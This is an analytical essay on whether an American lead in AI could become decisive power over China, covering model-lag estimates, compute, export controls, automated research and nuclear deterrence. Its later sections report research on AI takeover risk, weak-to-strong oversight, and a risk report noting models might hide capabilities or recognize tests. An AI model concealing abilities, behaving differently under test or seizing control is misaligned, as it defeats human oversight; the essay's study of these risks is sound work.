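| Adoption | Disputed | Anthropic's 2028 version of the entente |

Aschenbrenner's strategy requires a lead in unreleased models because an intelligence explosion would begin with systems available only inside a laboratory. The deterrence strategy doesn't require a lead in models, released or unreleased.

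### Released models

The most recent estimate puts the best Chinese model about three months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high as each open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

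The lag depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so customers could use a Chinese model of this quality only 52 days after the American one. An average is more informative than any of these figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026.

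Both methods measure how long ago America was at China's present level, which may differ from how long China will take to reach America's present level.

Other estimates put the lead higher. The US government's testing center judged in April that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Axios thought the release of Kimi K3 in July had erased much of that lead, but in November Dan Wang still put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

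Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test or accidentally train on its questions. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai. An estimate of three months therefore probably understates the gap in everyday usefulness.

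Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo is open-weight but American, and Raschka found it 177 days behind. More importantly, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If so, comparisons that use only open-weight models make China look weaker than it is.

According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap narrowed from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. It may have widened since. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when it came out in October. By December 4 it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But one round of American releases doesn't establish a trend,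 and the next Chinese release could narrow the gap again.

### Hacking ability

The gap in cybersecurity matters more to the strategic argument, because hacking is one of the ways a short lead might be decisive. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

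After Barry's estimate came out, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on three new simulated networks. Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, so the gap with the frontier on this test was four or five months (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July and six to ten for most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since the summer.

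A model that is half a year behind can still do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It did so by studying security fixes that the developers had published but that hadn't yet reached users. America's lead in hacking may help it attack China without doing much to protect it from Chinese attacks.

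### What the laboratories keep to themselves

None of these estimates covers models that companies use internally, as Raschka acknowledges. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and OpenAI canceled a release in September over safety concerns. The lead that matters for an intelligence explosion is

true lead = released lead + time American laboratories hold models back − time Chinese laboratories do

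Suppose that American companies' released models are three months ahead, and that American companies use a model internally for four months before selling it while Chinese companies do so for one. The true American lead would be six months. If Chinese companies held their models back longer than American ones, it could be close to zero. American companies have more reason to hold models back, since their strongest models raise more safety concerns and they don't need an immediate release to prove that they have caught up. But this is a guess about motives, and no outsider can check it for either country.

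### Computing power

America's lead in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Wang also estimates a ratio of about seven to one, while Parrack puts it at nine to one.

Epoch AI worked out the shares mainly from customs records, since companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and must then ship them abroad. Yam News (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of their total performance, because many of its chips are weaker models.

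Customs records show where chips are shipped, which isn't always where their users are, so American chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's total. The records also miss chips smuggled under false declarations and chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Chinese developers therefore probably have more computing power than the 10 percent figure implies, but the undercount would have to be very large for the two countries to be close to parity.

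The advantage could also shrink quickly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the world adds about 2.5 times as much new AI computing capacity each year as it did the year before. At that rate, about 60 percent of all capacity ever installed is less than a year old. If a change in export rules let China buy 25 percent of one year's new capacity instead of 10 percent, its share of the total would rise from 10 to 19 percent within that year. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) similarly argues that democracies have only a "narrow window" to pull ahead.

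### Adoption

The lead in adoption is the hardest to measure, partly because the data cover different kinds of AI. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Stanford study showing that China installs more industrial robots than America and produces more AI patents and publications. But patents are a poor measure of how widely AI is used, and most industrial robots don't run on frontier models. USCC finds that permissive licenses and low prices are speeding up the spread of Chinese models abroad. Anthropic replies that large companies still use these models less than closed American ones.

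Leads in computing and adoption can also work against each other. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that cloud companies run Chinese open-weight models on American hardware. Nvidia's sales then count toward American dominance in chips while helping Moonshot and DeepSeek find users.

### How far the lead is from the targets

Aschenbrenner calls two years a healthy lead, and Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be attainable by 2028. Most current estimates of the American lead are between three and nine months, and the longest, 10 months on private benchmarks, is less than half of Aschenbrenner's two years.

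The lead would have to grow quickly to reach either target. If America is *L* months ahead now, and China progresses at a fraction *c* of the American pace, then after *t* months

lead = *L* + (1 − *c*) × *t*

If America starts with a three-month lead and has two years to extend it, Chinese progress would have to fall to about 63 percent of the American pace for the lead to reach 12 months by the end of 2028. With a seven-month starting lead, it would have to fall to about 79 percent. For a 24-month lead, the figures are about 13 and 29 percent. A 12-month lead, the lower end of Anthropic's range, looks possible, but the upper end, which is also Aschenbrenner's standard, would require Chinese progress to nearly stop.

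Parrack's estimates support the lower end. He thinks a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the computing advantage because researchers can't do everything in parallel. China would then progress at 53 percent of the American pace, and a lead of three to seven months would grow to between 14 and 18 months after two years.

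America already had far more computing power in 2025, yet the gap in models was narrowing. Lambert finds it "surprising" that the difference in computing hasn't given closed models a growing lead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written in 2025, offers a partial explanation. America divides its chips among many companies and uses, so a fivefold national advantage might yield a lead of only three to six months. Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation, which would mean better enforcement could widen the gap. Interconnects gives Moonshot more credit, describing Kimi K3 as the work of a laboratory that did well on data, algorithms and architecture with far fewer resources. If work like that is the main reason the gap narrowed, tighter rules would help America less.

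### Export controls

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times since the start of 2025. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April, then let sales resume that summer in return for a share of the revenue. It later agreed to sales of the stronger H200, but in November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. A forecast that assumes steady enforcement through 2028 therefore assumes more consistency than American policy has shown so far.

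RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) judges that the controls have substantially slowed China despite late and leaky enforcement. It explains that China could still produce good models because a laboratory can gather enough chips for one big training run, even though the controls make it much harder to supply a whole industry. Moonshot's experience in July 2026 fits this explanation well. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, demand had used up its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers.

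Critics answer that scarcity pushes Chinese companies to find more efficient methods and gives Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry. Anthropic accepts that Chinese laboratories are innovating but doesn't think that is enough, because finding better algorithms also takes a lot of computing power. It adds that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls. Both sides may be right, since controls could hold China back until 2028 and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2035. That would matter little to Aschenbrenner, who expects AGI well before then, but a lot to anyone who thinks AGI is further away.

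### Smuggling and rented chips

Smuggling can show up in trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the difference as a sign of smuggling, though mismatched records can have innocent causes. Separately, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

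These sums are small next to American spending. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. But a few billion dollars of chips could matter a great deal to a single lab. Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

Renting chips may be the bigger loophole. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. This was legal because export law covered chip sales but not remote access. The November rule is meant to end the practice, so the next generation of Chinese models will be a reasonable test of how much those companies depended on rented chips.

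### Chinese chip output

China can't yet replace American chips with its own. Anthropic cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's is growing faster. Chinese manufacturers lack the most advanced lithography machines and can't make enough of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the Commission agrees that China is short of computing power.

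In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that the chips China could already make were good enough. He was unsure how many China could produce, and quantity has turned out to be its bigger problem.

American chipmakers also depend on China. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials they buy comes from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths they need, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. Beijing could restrict these supplies to slow American production. China would lose revenue and Washington could retaliate, but these drawbacks would seem less serious to a government that thought it was about to lose a race for superintelligence.

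### Theft and distillation

Theft and distillation both let a follower save years of work, but someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, even if its developer has never released it. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, and the copy is usually worse than the original. A laboratory that relied only on distillation would always be somewhat behind, so distillation can keep a lead short without ending it.

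American companies could limit distillation by getting better at detecting fraudulent accounts or by selling less access to their best models, though selling less would reduce their revenue. Anthropic wants Congress to make distillation attacks clearly illegal, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill against them. Anthropic also argues that chip controls would help, because distillation itself requires computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names the crackdown as one reason that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. If distillation explains most of China's success, the gap should widen within a release or two once access gets harder. If the gap stays the same, Lambert's more flattering account of Moonshot will seem more plausible.

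Companies can't protect their model weights from theft by changing whom they sell to. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal much of it overnight, and he thinks the laboratories will need government help to keep a state from stealing the weights. A lead in computing power is safer from theft, because nobody can copy a data center.

### Electricity

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the main limit on the largest training clusters. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and American permits can take a decade. Anthropic says China has abundant, cheap energy but not enough chips to use it.

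For now Anthropic has the better argument. Spare electricity lets China run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for having few of them. The American share of new computing power was still rising in early 2026, so power shortages hadn't yet sent most of the new chips elsewhere. But customs records don't show whether anyone has plugged those chips in. If China learns to mass-produce chips, or buys them, while American data centers are still waiting for grid connections, its electricity advantage could quickly become important.

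### What changes when AI does the research

A small American lead today might not stay small after companies automate AI research, mainly because a laboratory with more chips could then run more researchers as well as more experiments. Moonshot can now partly make up for its lack of chips with talented people. Once the best researchers are AI systems, the chip shortage that made Moonshot turn away subscribers would also limit how many researchers it could run.

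Each month of lead would also be worth more. If research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's rate.

Parrack's speed estimate gives a rough idea of how the lead might change. Suppose the automated phase involves work that would take China 12 months. At 1.9 times the speed, America would finish it in a little over six. The table shows how many months ahead America would be when it finished, assuming no further theft.

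| | China starts 3 months behind | China starts 7 months behind | China steals the weights at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| American research 1.9 times as fast | 9 | 13 | 6 |
| Equal speeds | 3 | 7 | 0 |

A single theft at the start would erase America's existing lead, but America would build a new one with its advantage in computing. Continuing theft would be much worse, because if Chinese spies could copy each new model within a few weeks, America would never be more than a few weeks ahead, however many chips it had. Security during the automated phase could therefore matter more than the size of the lead beforehand.

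If China pools its chips and America doesn't, a single Chinese project might work about as fast as an American company, even though America has seven times as much computing power in total. In 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power, Google about 15 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. It imagined China putting two-thirds of its national supply into one project. Two-thirds of China's present share would be about 7 percent of the world's total, similar to OpenAI's share in 2025.

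If China pooled its chips, Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies would have to give up chips they need for their own customers, and the government would have to choose a project to back before knowing which approach works best. America could also pool its chips, which is part of the case for a national AGI project. If both countries did so, America's advantage would return to about seven to one, and its research might be nearly three times as fast as China's, assuming Parrack's relationship between computing power and speed still held.

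Distillation would probably become less useful to China. A company with an automated researcher has good reason to use it internally before selling access, and nobody can distill a model they can't query. The gap between unreleased models could then grow while the gap between released ones stayed at a few months. American officials who watched only the public rankings would underestimate their country's lead, and Chinese officials deciding whether they still had time to respond might underestimate it too.

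## Whether a lead becomes decisive power

Automated research could widen the American lead, but the United States would still have to turn better AI into military power before China caught up, and keep control of that AI. Research could speed up enormously without producing any new American weapons. Even a weapon that could disarm China wouldn't make the United States dominant if Americans had lost control of the AI that designed it.

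### How much AI has sped up AI research

OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimated rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for customers. The agents are also expensive, with the heaviest users' bills as high as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). This expense favors the country with more chips.

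Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the figure in a list of complaints about the company, Amodei replied that it was ordinary business.

The work AI can't do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast. Doing half the work would double the speed, but a tenfold speedup would require AI to do 90 percent of it, with no delays from waiting for chips or experiments.

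METR tried to measure the speed itself. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily narrow the range (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

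The AI Futures Project built a forecast on this estimate. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup that large by November 2026. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which would be AGI.

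This forecast relies heavily on one company's recent results. Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues tried give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but the methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If AI's 80 percent share holds across METR's whole range, the speedup from AI could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5 times. The group's view of the pace has also changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario they published in 2025. By November the group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of that scenario.

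Nobody has yet measured anything close to a tenfold speedup.

### A six-month lead at ten times the speed

Suppose an American laboratory automates its research and starts working at ten times the normal speed, while China is six months of ordinary progress behind. Over the next six months, the laboratory makes 60 months of ordinary progress. If China continues at normal speed, it reaches the point where the laboratory began and is then five years of ordinary progress behind. That is about the gap between the models of late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and those of late 2026.

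The result changes a lot if China speeds up too. If China works at *r* times normal speed, then

gap after six months = 6 + 6 × (10 − *r*) months of ordinary progress

| China's research speed | Gap after six months |
|---|---|
| Normal | 60 months |
| 3 times normal | 48 months |
| 5 times normal | 36 months |
| 10 times normal | 6 months |

In the last row, China is still six months of ordinary progress behind, but at ten times normal speed it can make that much progress in about 18 days.

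Five years is therefore close to the best case for America. Chinese developers' models are only months behind American ones, so they will probably get useful automated researchers months later, though with fewer chips to run them on. They might get them sooner by theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe its weights.

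At today's speeds, AI's acceleration of research has only a small effect on the lead. If American research ran at 1.7 times its normal speed and Chinese research got no help from AI, a six-month gap would grow by about four months in half a year. Acceleration on this scale improves America's odds of keeping a lead but doesn't make the lead decisive.

### From research to weapons

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect AI to compress a century of progress into a few years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, count predictions like this as technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle between an invention and its effects. They agree that AI will transform society, but they expect the pace of that change to depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor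 had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

They are writing about society in general, but armies are organizations too. In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armor. Germany won in six weeks, largely because it had grouped its tanks into divisions that trained together and talked by radio.

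The slower stages limit how much faster research can speed up a new weapon. If a weapon needs 12 months of research and then 36 months of testing, production and training, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total from 48 months to about 37. AI could shorten the other stages as well, and Aschenbrenner expects robots to do this, but someone has to build the robots first. Even the Manhattan Project, with almost unlimited money and priority, needed about three years from the Army's takeover in 1942 to the bombing of Hiroshima.

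The argument from institutions is weaker for AI research and hacking. AI research happens inside a few companies that can reorganize quickly, so slow institutions elsewhere won't do much to stop an intelligence explosion. Hacking needs no factories and few trained troops. For most other kinds of military power, though, Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that a six-month lead would be long enough. If they are right, America is just as likely to lead in AI but less likely to turn that lead into dominance.

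### Finding and stopping nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent relies on sensors that find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage them, and defenses that stop any missiles that are still launched. To disarm China this way, the United States would have to disable or intercept missiles based in silos, on trucks and in submarines.

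Silos are the easiest targets because they don't move. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), calculate that the chance of an American submarine-launched missile destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 80 percent.

Missiles on trucks are a harder target. In the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example of what a technological lead can do, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's few dozen mobile Scud launchers. The US Air Force's own survey of the war found no firm proof that they had destroyed even one. Sensors have improved greatly since, and Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones and faster data processing are making nuclear forces much harder to hide. But Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can also help the side that is hiding, by producing better decoys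 and false signals. The hider doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's, because it only has to keep the attacker unsure which trucks carry missiles.

Submarines may become easier to find too. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would likely become transparent by the 2050s. If superintelligence compresses a century of progress into ten years, it could do thirty years of detection research in three. The US Navy would then have to build the sensors and spread them across the areas where the submarines patrol. China has only about six ballistic missile submarines, and they are noisy by American standards. Russia's are quieter, and America would have to overcome Russia's deterrent as well to gain a strategic monopoly.

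Missile defense is the weakest part of the case. Aschenbrenner cites the night in April 2024 when Israel and its partners reportedly stopped 99 percent of some 300 Iranian drones and missiles. But many of those were drones that took hours to arrive. When Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles with conventional warheads that October, around 30 hit a single Israeli air base.

Intercontinental missiles are harder to stop than either. In *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a panel of the American Physical Society doubted that the United States could reliably stop even a small North Korean attack within 15 years. It estimated that a space-based system would need about 16,000 interceptors to counter ten missiles fired together, since most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. At that ratio, stopping 300 missiles would take nearly half a million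 interceptors. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, so his premises don't rule out that number, but China would see the interceptors being launched.

The fastest way to disarm a rival might be to block its launch orders by hacking its command network. This would suit a short lead best because it requires little construction, but governments have been preparing for threats to their command networks since the Cold War. Nuclear command networks tend to be old and isolated from the internet, and part of the American one ran on eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that a small crew in a bunker could order a launch if an attack killed the leadership. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for the captain in case the government is destroyed. A country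 that feared American AI could also authorize its commanders in advance to fire, or launch as soon as it detected incoming missiles. Either policy would make an accidental war more likely but a disarming attack much harder.

Aschenbrenner's "seems likely" implies a probability of 55 to 80 percent, which is far too high for a country six months ahead. That range is more believable for a country that has had superintelligence for several years and has built the factories, provided its rivals haven't used those years to catch up.

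### Why a few surviving warheads are enough

An attack on a nuclear deterrent has to be almost perfect. Suppose China has 300 warheads that can reach the United States. An American attack destroys 97 percent of them, and missile defense stops 80 percent of the rest. Each warhead then has a 0.6 percent chance of getting through (0.03 × 0.2), which sounds tiny. But if the chances are independent, the probability that none gets through is

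(1 − 0.006)³⁰⁰ ≈ 16%

America would therefore lose at least one city about five times in six. To be 95 percent sure of losing none, it would have to cut each warhead's chance of reaching a city to less than 1 in 5,800, for example by destroying 99 percent of the warheads and intercepting more than 98 percent of the rest.

The chances wouldn't really be independent. A successful attack on the command network could stop every missile at once, which makes a perfect result more likely than this calculation suggests. But one submarine the Americans missed could fire a dozen missiles.

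McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, China can deter an attack on its arsenal as long as an American president believes that a few warheads might survive. No one could rehearse the attack, so the president would have to rely on the AI's assurance that it had found every launcher. A president who wasn't sure of controlling the AI would have little reason to believe that assurance.

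A weak country with a small nuclear arsenal can deny the United States a decisive advantage. North Korea is weak by most measures of national power, and its economy is about a thousandth the size of America's. But it has perhaps 50 warheads, and it has defied American demands to disarm for two decades.

Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from everything, though. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed. With a long enough lead in AI, America might become many times richer than China, win over its trading partners and beat its forces in a conventional war without disabling its nuclear deterrent. That would be subnuclear dominance, which is considerably more likely than a strategic monopoly.

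### Tegmark's objection

The argument so far depends on the United States being able to control its own AI. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thinks the entente strategy fails because this assumption is wrong. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, and he expects companies to build it before anyone finds out. If he is right, the AI would hold the decisive power, whichever country built it first.

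He calls the contest a "suicide race" because everybody loses as soon as anyone reaches the finish, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He calls the entente a delusion because it treats this suicide race as an arms race. He would rather have countries develop "tool AI", meaning systems useful for particular purposes that people can still control. He thinks Washington and Beijing would each ban AGI at home because neither wants to be overthrown by its own companies' software.

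Tegmark also tried to measure the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), written with Joshua Engels and colleagues. They studied games in which weaker AI models supervise stronger ones, then calculated how well a chain of supervisors would work, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. They set the gap between the first supervisor and the final system at 400 Elo points, which in chess means the stronger player should win about ten games for every one it loses. The calculated success rate was 52 percent in a debating game and between 9 and 14 percent in the three others, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code. These are simple games, and developers have other tools, such as inspecting a model's internal workings. But the gap between people and superintelligence could be much larger than 400 points.

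If Tegmark is right, America could have a 90 percent chance of leading in AI and a close to zero chance of dominating, even if China does nothing.

### What a lead buys

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both give the usual reply, that a lead provides time to make AI safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants that time. In September 2026 he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

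But a faster pace of research helps a country gain power much more than it helps people keep control. In the example above, a six-month lead grows into five years of progress, but people would still have only six months to understand systems five years beyond anything they had seen.

The best time for the leader to pause is before its rival automates its research. Until then, a month's pause gives the rival only a month of ordinary progress to catch up. Once both sides are working at ten times normal speed, an 18-day pause would erase a lead of six months' ordinary progress. A government that waits for clear signs of danger may no longer be able to pause without losing its lead.

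Automated researchers could also work on safety. At ten times the normal speed, they could fit five years of safety research into the same six months. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its foundation's board, describes this as the hope behind current plans, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). But people would have to judge safety research done by systems they aren't sure they can trust. This approach might still work if checking a solution is much easier than finding one, or if the early automated researchers are reliable enough to help with their successors.

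Supporters of the entente can also answer that American restraint wouldn't stop China from building the same thing. This is a fair objection to the US holding back alone, but Tegmark wants both governments to hold back, and the objection doesn't make American control any more likely.

### Whether anyone can assume control

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. One of its main claims is that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models might recognize tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger.

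METR reviewed this part of the case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

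METR's finding is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it counts against American dominance. Superintelligence, by definition, wouldn't have the limits that reassured METR. Those limits may already be loosening, since METR thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

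Christiano is much more worried. In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and the president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer the lectures are named after, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

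Christiano has also given numbers:

- The chance of a takeover in the next year is about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- Over three years it is near 50 percent if the laboratories take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).
- Without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance that within a year someone will have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to Patel.

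Dividing the first number by the third gives a rough estimate for step three, keeping control. If a takeover next year would require superintelligence of that kind, people would lose control within the year in about 30 percent of the cases where it arrived. The eventual figure would be higher, because a system that arrived late in the year would have had little time to take over. Christiano also told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under human control, although several together might do better.

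These are one expert's judgments, and other researchers would give much lower numbers. But even a moderate risk of losing control lowers the odds that a lead brings dominance. Suppose America has an 80 percent chance of getting ahead without rivals stopping it, and an even chance of then keeping control. Its chance of dominance is at most 40 percent. Raising the chance of getting ahead to 90 percent would add 5 points, while raising the chance of keeping control to 70 percent would add 16. On these numbers, even an American official who cared only about dominance should put safety research ahead of a faster race.

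Christiano advises the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. The Americans might then see their models going wrong but be unable to slow down, because China would be close behind with its copy.

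## Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

The United States could lead in AI, keep control of it and still fail to achieve dominance because a rival sabotaged the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to try but don't estimate the probability. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated it in December 2025, after reviewing the arguments on both sides.

### Delaney's estimate

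For simplicity, Delaney assumes that America leads and China decides whether to attack. He gives three premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold:

1. China expects to be "near-totally disempowered" if America alone gets superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power (about 70 percent).
2. China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
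3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't delay the US by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China delays the US, which carries on anyway | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
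| China delays the US, which backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that sabotage and threats slow AI by at least six months. His premises imply a higher figure, because China causes a delay that long in both of the last two rows, which add up to 42 percent.

The 70 percent is about what Chinese leaders will believe, so it can't be used as the chance that superintelligence brings decisive power. They might fear a project that would never have given America that power. They might also miss a real danger, since Delaney notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. America's chance of dominance might be highest if Chinese leaders miss the danger, because they wouldn't try to stop the project.

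The remaining 75 percent isn't the chance of American dominance either, because it includes futures in which the United States is fighting a war with China and futures in which China's AI is close enough behind that China sees no threat. Even if nobody interfered, the United States would have to be ahead, control its AI and turn it into power.

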